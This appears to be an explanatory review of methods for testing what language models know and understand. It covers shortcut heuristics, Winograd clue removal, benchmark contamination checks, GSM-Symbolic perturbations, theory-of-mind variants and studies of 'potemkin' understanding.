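A good excuse also makes a prediction. If the answer format is to blame, the model should fail other questions in that format and improve when the format changes. The case that knowledge is missing becomes strong when such predictions fail and the results look like this:

1. The model fails in several formats, including ones where it only has to prefer the right answer to a wrong one.
2. It succeeds on similar questions that make the same demands but need different knowledge.
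3. More attempts, time to reason and examples about other facts don't lift it above guessing.
4. Its errors look like guesses or follow a simpler rule.
5. Probes find no more trace of the right answer than of a random one, and teaching the model the fact takes as much training as teaching it something new.

Few studies check all of these. The experiment with invented celebrities comes close for reversed facts, because the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, and extra attempts didn't help. The missing knowledge is the link from the description to the name, since the model can still give the description when given the name.

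Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, provide a check of the second kind for false-belief stories. They asked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model about the character who moves the object, and so always knows where it is. The model's answers still depended on what the other character knew and on whether the text used a word like "thinks". The difficulty of false beliefs can't explain this, because the character who moves the object doesn't have one. The result suggests that the model's grasp of the situation was incomplete.

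The smallest OLMo 2 model is the best candidate for lacking the ability altogether. Its answers barely changed with what the character had seen, in either wording, and it mostly named the object's real location. But explicit scaffolds helped larger base models answer correctly on a harder version of the test, so a tester should try one on this model before concluding that the ability is missing.

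## When a right answer shows more than recall or a shortcut

Right answers need checking too, because a model can answer a question correctly without the ability the question is meant to test. It may have guessed correctly, seen the question and its answer during training, or followed a rule of thumb that happens to work on that test. Someone who thinks that knowing is answering correctly can ignore how the model got its answers as long as it keeps scoring well. But how it got them is crucial to someone who thinks that understanding needs connected knowledge, because recall and rules of thumb both tend to fail when the case changes.

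Luck is the easiest of these explanations to rule out. On 20 questions with two options each, random guessing scores 60% or more about one time in four. On 200 questions, it does so about three times in 1,000. But a longer test doesn't rule out memorized answers or rules of thumb if the extra questions come from the same collection.

### Rules that fit the test

Researchers often train and test a model on different parts of the same collection of questions, so a rule of thumb that works in training also works in the test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied this in natural language inference, a task where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models had learned to say yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In MNLI, a standard training collection, 2,158 examples supported this rule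 and only 261 contradicted it. The researchers tested the rule and two narrower versions of it.

| Rule: say yes if the second sentence is | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the first | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| An unbroken stretch of the first | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
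| A complete grammatical unit of the first | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted → The judges shouted | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs from templates, and the rules gave the wrong answer on half of them. A model that follows the rules should score about 100% on the half where they work and 0% on the other. A model that guesses should score about 50% on both halves, and one that understands the sentences should do well on both.

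The four models tested included BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, and mostly scored below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Guessing would have got half of those right, so a score of zero is strong evidence that BERT was following a rule. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of the pairs and did about equally well whether the rules were right or wrong, so the rules don't explain their mistakes.

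BERT could tell subjects from objects in other tests, so the researchers mainly blamed the training examples. When they retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs like those in the new test, BERT did very well on it. They then repeated the retraining but left out some types of pair. BERT handled some of the missing types, but scored 0% on pairs in which a passive first sentence implied the second. The extra training had included many pairs in which a passive first sentence didn't imply the second, so BERT had probably replaced one rule with another.

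### Questions with the necessary information removed

Another way to look for shortcuts is to delete what a model needs in order to answer. In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd schema challenge. A typical question asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% of the sentences right, and GPT-3 got nearly 90% in 2020, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*

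In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large, which had trained on similar questions and scored 89.7% on the challenge. They deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the last part, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It should have scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, but scored 60.7% on the first version and 64.9% on the second.

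Some questions contain clues that give away the answer without the rest of the sentence. In one, a man with broken ankles is walking on crutches, and "they" should be unnecessary in a month. "Unnecessary" fits crutches better than ankles, whatever the rest of the sentence says. RoBERTa also answered the trophy question correctly in both damaged versions, but the researchers found some evidence that the model had memorized this question, which is the best-known example from the challenge.

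If such clues settle a share c of the questions and the model guesses the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)/2. A score of 64.9% therefore means the clues settle about 30% of the questions. They can't account for most of the 89.7%, although other shortcuts might depend on the whole sentence.

Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 25%. A model that always chose the trophy would get half the single sentences right but none of the pairs. RoBERTa's score fell to 79.4% under this rule. Paired scoring doesn't remove every shortcut. Quanta Magazine describes a pair in which a sports car passed a mail truck because it was going "faster" or "slower". A model that only associates sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness will get both sentences right.

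WinoGrande, a newer collection of about 44,000 sentences, was filtered to remove questions with obvious clues. RoBERTa scored 53% on damaged versions of the remaining questions, close to chance. On the intact questions, it got 71.5% of individual sentences right and got both sentences right in 58.5% of pairs.

### Questions the model has already seen

Test questions often end up in training data because both come from the web. Researchers call this contamination. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two collections of test questions, BIG-bench and DROP.

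Developers can search their training data for long runs of words that match a test question. Some tests, such as BIG-bench, have a unique string of characters in their files to make such searches easier. But a search for exact matches will miss translated or reworded questions, and outsiders usually can't search the data.

Outsiders can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the second half word for word. They can also check the model's working. Ananya describes experiments by Nouha Dziri and colleagues in which older GPT models sometimes gave the right product of two numbers after getting the intermediate steps wrong, which suggests they had memorized the product.

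In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a published file of test questions. The tester compares the probability the model gives the file in its published order with the probabilities it gives shuffled versions. If the published order is arbitrary and the model wasn't trained on the file, that order has a one in 100 chance of getting a higher probability than all of 99 random orders. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, and it won't detect training on the questions separately or in another order.

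Writing new questions avoids these problems, as long as they are as hard as the old ones. On AA-Omniscience, models scored almost the same on the private questions as on the published ones, so there is little sign that contamination raised those scores. But only some tests have such comparisons. Deveci and Ataman say that when models score very high on a test, people generally don't know whether the main reason is better ability or contamination.

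### Old questions with new details

Researchers can also change a published question so that its memorized answer is wrong. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. One problem describes 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and the rest bouncy balls, and asks how many are bouncy balls. The researchers turned 100 such problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers, under conditions that kept the answers sensible.

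They also made versions with an extra clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
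|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models match questions to patterns in their training data instead of genuinely reasoning, but there are serious objections to both kinds of evidence.

The drops in the third column are small, and the scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that such variation is normal. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. The new numbers were also larger. The original toy problem had 14 bouncy balls, but the template allowed only 85 to 200. The post estimates that, on this template, the larger numbers alone would cut Phi-3.5-mini's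 chance of doing all the sums correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. That 4.5-point fall is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 of the 25 models, accounting for a model's tendency to get all versions of an easy question right and all versions of a hard one wrong. The drop was statistically significant for only eight models, and for four of those it was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. The causes also seemed to differ. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the sums itself, so its trouble was probably arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

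Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their drops aren't significant under the critics' assumptions. The drops could still be real. With only 100 original questions, each model's original score is uncertain by several points, so the test could easily miss a true drop of 3 or 4 points.

Chance and larger numbers can't explain the last column, where GPT-4o lost 32 points. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, offers another explanation, that many of the added clauses may be relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones in the same style. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 new clauses to be irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change his total.

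With all the clauses included, the drops were similar to those in 2024. With only the 117 approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-4o was the version available when the original study came out, so its smaller drop must be due to the choice of clauses rather than improvements in models.

The filter may have kept the easiest clauses as well as the fairest, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Some of the 2024 errors were also unreasonable, since a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi. But the huge drops are no longer good evidence that models can't reason about school maths. Current models still fail some tests of this kind. On the paired everyday questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than people to act as if a missing obstacle were there.

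### Altered stories about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could pass standard false-belief stories but fail when he changed a detail, such as making a container transparent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether models trained to reason before answering do better. Because newer models might have trained on Ullman's public stories, the researchers wrote new ones with the same kinds of change.

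Each model answered two questions about each of seven altered stories. A fully correct answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 9. All of them had been perfect or nearly perfect on the standard stories.

In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Answering without reasoning, Claude said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. The researchers conclude that reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. The Claude results fit this, but they come from only 14 questions and one model.

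Every model failed one story completely. Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase, because the flower is now in plain view. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have applied a rule of thumb from the standard stories. But the story says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and a careful reader might think he would go to the chest first. De Haan and colleagues didn't test people on the story. They could have separated the two explanations by asking the models whether Adu can see the flower as he walks in.

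The researchers also cite results on larger collections of stories, but these come from an earlier study of older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. On one collection, o1-preview averaged 68.0%, with 100% on false beliefs and only 36% on true ones. GPT-4o averaged 59.5%, with 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. Adding each model's two scores and subtracting 100, as for the OLMo 2 models, gives 36 for o1-preview and 19 for GPT-4o. So o1-preview's answers depended more on what the character had seen than GPT-4o's did, but its perfect score on false beliefs greatly overstates how well it tracked them.

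### Proofs of open problems

An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorize. The invariant subspace problem was one example. An operator turns each vector in a space into another vector, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The axis of a spinning globe, for example, is an invariant subspace. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

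"Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a five-page paper on December 2, 2026, signed by its model Claude, that answers the problem in the negative with a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

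A guess of "no" would have had a fair chance of being right, but nobody could produce a full proof by guessing. A rule of thumb that usually works isn't enough either, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. The model may have used methods from earlier work, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples on other kinds of space decades before. Mathematicians do the same, and applying earlier methods to an unsolved case is a good example of putting knowledge to new use.

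The proof is therefore very strong evidence that the model can do original mathematics, but we can't estimate how often it succeeds without knowing how many open problems it tried and how many attempts it made at each. A proof checker also lets researchers discard failed attempts, which people who ask ordinary questions usually can't do.

One proof also covers only a small part of its subject. A tester could find out more by changing the conditions of the theorem. The answer becomes yes if the space is finite-dimensional with at least two dimensions. It is also yes if the space is too large to be separable, because the vectors that an operator produces from a single starting vector can't fill such a space. A model could have learned both facts from textbooks. Asking which step of the new proof fails in each case would be a better test, since no textbook could have contained the answer when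 the paper came out.

### What a perturbation test must contain

A model can have a real ability that is narrower than it looks. Ananya describes a test in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62, first in base ten and then in base nine, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did better than chance on such sums in base nine, but much worse than in base ten. Four kinds of question would distinguish a general grasp of addition from three narrower things.

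| What the model has | Published sums | New sums, no carrying | New sums with carrying | Base nine, with carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A rule that never carries | Right only without carrying | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ability to add in base ten | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| General grasp of addition | Right | Right | Right | Right |

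The third column of sums matters because a test must include cases where the suspected rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built half their sentence pairs to be such cases. A test also needs some changes that should alter the answer and some that shouldn't, with credit only for getting both right, as in Harding and Sharadin's test. Otherwise a model can score well by always expecting a false belief or always ignoring extra information.

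The changed questions should be no harder in other ways, or the tester should measure the extra difficulty separately. In GSM-Symbolic, that would have meant keeping the numbers at their original size or giving the models a calculator. People should also answer the changed questions before any model does, to show whether the expected answers are clear. The added clauses and the story about the flower both needed this check.

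Fifty versions of one question aren't independent, so they show only how reliably a model handles that question. A claim about a whole topic needs many different starting questions, including some changed in ways the model wasn't trained on. After training on certain types of sentence pair, BERT did very well on new pairs of those types but scored 0% on a set of passive sentences, a failure that testing only the trained types would have missed.

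## Whether models that can explain a concept can also use it

We can test how general an ability is by changing the details of a question, or by keeping the concept the same and changing what the model has to do with it. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognize and write one too. If a model can only define a haiku, its definition is poor evidence that it understands haikus.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a reason to doubt that doing well on an exam written for people shows that a model understands the subject. Such exams contain only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and they work for people because of the way people misunderstand things.

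### Why a short exam works for people

People misunderstand what a haiku is in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner who knows the usual misunderstandings can rule them all out with a few questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and they write the correct interpretation as f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

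if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

A potemkin is any x that the model gets wrong in this situation. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Here is an invented case in which people can interpret "haiku" in only three ways.

| Who is judging | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem? | Is a 4-6-4 poem? |
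|---|---|---|---|
| A person who understands | No | Yes | No |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| A person who thinks any three short lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the person who understands haikus rejects the 5-8-5 poem, so that question alone is a keystone for people. The model also rejects that poem but accepts the 4-6-4 poem, and no person in the table would give that combination of answers. The exam would be valid for models if they could misunderstand haikus only in the ways that people do.

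When Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to supply the last word of the third line. It answered "soft", but when they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

### How often models failed to use what they had defined

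Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and nine ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested three uses of the concepts:

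- **Classifying.** The model decides whether something is an example of the concept.
- **Generating.** The model produces an example that meets extra conditions, such as a poem about friendship that contains the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changes something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gets half the classification questions right and the researchers doubled the error rate for that task:

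potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than guessing, and 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so 0.40 means that 40% were wrong. (The conference version gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

The next table gives the share of wrong answers in each subject, as a simple average over the seven models with the doubling removed.

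| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were good at recognizing examples from game theory but bad at producing them, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. The tasks may explain much of this. One game theory task was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of outcomes that no player could improve on without making another worse off. A model could understand that idea and still fail to construct the table. For the biases, the models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias. The right answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists, so some of the answers may be debatable.

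### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a mistaken but consistent idea of it, or no settled idea at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model the items it had written and asked whether each was an example. A model with a consistent idea, even a wrong one, should classify the items the same way it did when it wrote them.

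The researchers doubled the rate of disagreement to get an incoherence score. The score averaged 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, which means both contradicted themselves on almost a third of their own examples. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an incoherence score of only 0.09, yet it failed every game theory task that required it to generate an example.

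A second automated procedure starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also grades versions of those answers to which it has added a subtle error. In one case, Claude wrote a question asking how two people are related if their great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

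The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which gives a score of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because the procedure does not count wrong answers that the model also marks as right. But a mismatch shows only that one of several steps went wrong, and missing a deliberately subtle error may be a lapse of attention. The score for o3-mini was 0.66, although it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples.

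### Does a mistake show a lack of understanding?

The formal definition is much stricter than the ordinary idea of understanding. It requires f and f\* to match everywhere, so a single mislabelled poem is enough for potemkin understanding. But people who understand haikus also miscount syllables sometimes. If these slips counted as part of a person's interpretation, there could be no keystones for people, because anyone who passed might still slip on the next poem. The theory therefore has to ignore slips and judge people by their competence, while the experiment counts every wrong answer from a model.

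The potemkin rates are less open to this objection than the definition is, because they measure how often models fail. Models got 27% of yes-or-no questions wrong, which is a lot to attribute to slips. Time to think should also reduce slips, but it didn't help consistently. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat better at classifying, about the same at generating, and much worse at editing, where it got 52% wrong to V3's 36%.

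On the other hand, GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so it knew enough to reject its own answer. Asking it to check the rhyme before replying might have fixed the poem, which would matter to anyone who thinks a model knows whatever a suitable prompt can bring out.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument, because no people took the tests. Experts wrote some of the examples and labelled others, but they didn't define the concepts and then use them under the same conditions. Mancoridis and colleagues instead present selected errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but the payoff tables are less so. People can do badly even on easy material, as the online workers did on McCoy and colleagues' sentences about doctors and lawyers.

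A definition may not be a good keystone for people either. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students memorize definitions they can't apply, and that other people can give examples of a concept they can't define. It also criticizes the lack of a human baseline and argues that doubling the error rates makes them harder to interpret. In undoing the doubling, it mistakenly halves the rates for generating and editing too, which the researchers hadn't doubled. Its author still regards the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, and guesses that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time.

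Mancoridis and colleagues haven't replied under the post, but their article deals with one of its points. They accept that a keystone may need more than a definition, and tried adding up to four classification questions to it. They counted a model that passed the keystone as understanding the concept if it then got ten more such questions right. They report that the share of cases meeting this standard rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four extra questions. They call the gain modest, but it means the longer keystone was about twice as good at picking out cases of understanding. The standard is also demanding, since someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 60% of the time.

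Other researchers have also found that models can explain concepts they fail to use. *CORE* (2025) reports that when models were asked about the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had just failed, they could usually state it accurately. GPT-4o, for example, correctly restated a theorem about the roots of polynomials. So being able to state a theorem is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with it.

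### Producing answers and judging them

Two years earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) had reported a different gap, between producing text and understanding it. A person who can write a good summary of an article can normally tell a good summary from a bad one. West and colleagues suspected this was less true of models, because training rewards them directly for producing text like an expert's and only indirectly for understanding it.

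"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 collections of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required choosing from a list. On 10 of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on seven, both models were. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate with the subtly wrong options.

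GPT-4 also made mistakes when answering questions about its own writing. It wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then said they had sketched only one design. People answered such questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed people would do even better on texts they had written themselves, but didn't test this.

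Judges accepted any answer that met the requirements in the written version of a task, but only one option counted as right in the multiple-choice version. A model could therefore lose marks by choosing another reasonable answer. This can't easily explain a score of 19%, since people did well with the same options, but it may account for some of the smaller gaps.

More recent models can show the opposite pattern. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging whether answers were acceptable, but did worse at listing the acceptable answers. On one type of task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Claude Opus 0.08 lower. This doesn't prove that the 2023 weakness has gone, because listing every acceptable answer is harder than writing one good answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly says that models usually check answers to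 factual questions better than they produce them, and warns that the two gaps may have different causes.

### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, brought the idea of potemkins to abstract puzzles. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Recent models do well on the original version, ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues asked whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in five other ways:

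1. **Define** it, by writing a program that carries out the rule.
2. **Classify** five new pairs of grids as following the rule or not, with no mistakes.
3. **Generate** a new pair that follows it.
4. **Edit** a faulty pair so that it follows the rule.
5. **Invert** it, by finding a starting grid that would produce a given result.

Programs score all the answers, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion about a Reddit post. The table shows the results on 400 public puzzles.

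| Model | Solves the puzzle | Defines | Classifies | Generates | Edits | Inverts | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
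| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% |

Gemini and Claude solve almost the same number of puzzles, but Gemini passes all five uses far more often. Kimi solves the fewest puzzles but passes all five uses as often as Claude.

Part of the drop in the last column occurs because a model has five chances to fail on each puzzle. If GPT-5.4's successes on the five uses were independent, it would pass all five on only 34.0% of the puzzles. It passed all five on 46.6%, since puzzles that are easy for one use tend to be easy for the others.

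The researchers therefore checked whether testing different uses reveals more than repeating one test. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed the tests of all five uses. Testing each use once found a failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times found one in 20.2%. Varying the use exposed some extra failures, but most would have appeared through repetition alone. So the failures look more like unreliable performance than evidence that the model can use a rule in one way but not another.

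Beger and colleagues see stronger evidence of potemkins in the models' programs. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another task, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will usually disagree with a wrong answer, so the way they selected cases nearly guarantees this result. Each task also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples, and some wrong answers may come from failing to do so. Giving the model its own correct program before the other tasks would show whether it can use a rule it already has.

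The models also did worse at defining the rule than at most ways of using it, unlike in the 2025 experiment. But a working program must define a concept much more precisely than a sentence about haikus does, so "explaining" a concept means something different in the two tests.

Some models had probably trained on the public puzzles, so the researchers made 50 new ones. The models solved between 17% and 64% of these, and passed all five uses on only 1% to 8%. Again, there is no proper human comparison. The researchers kept a new puzzle if a colleague who hadn't designed it could solve it, but they didn't measure how often people pass all five uses. They also ran most models at low reasoning settings to save money. Turning off Claude's reasoning cut its result on the public puzzles from 37.6% to 21.8%, so the scores might rise with more reasoning.

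### Whether the gap has narrowed

Recent models do well at many single uses of a concept, but they still can't reliably use it in every way a correct definition would lead us to expect. In PotARCin, models misclassified between about 4% (GPT-5.4) and 21% (MiniMax M2.5) of individual pairs, compared with 27% wrong answers in the 2025 experiment. The materials are too different for this comparison to measure progress precisely. The models did much worse on the new puzzles, where even GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of the wrong solutions that people had made.

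*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compares an older and a newer model in a game about competing sellers. Under standard conditions, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but never carried one out, while GPT-5-mini carried one out 18.5% of the time. In one of the other conditions, GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies as often as it described them, but still in only about a quarter of cases.

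Models show less sign of progress in how often they agree with themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. On the 2025 scale, those are incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33. Their average is 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts were different, so this doesn't prove that nothing has improved.

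The models did worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. Their agreement with themselves averaged 0.40, and GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13. But higher agreement isn't always a good sign. In a test based on medical errors that doctors had confirmed, the models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the errors.
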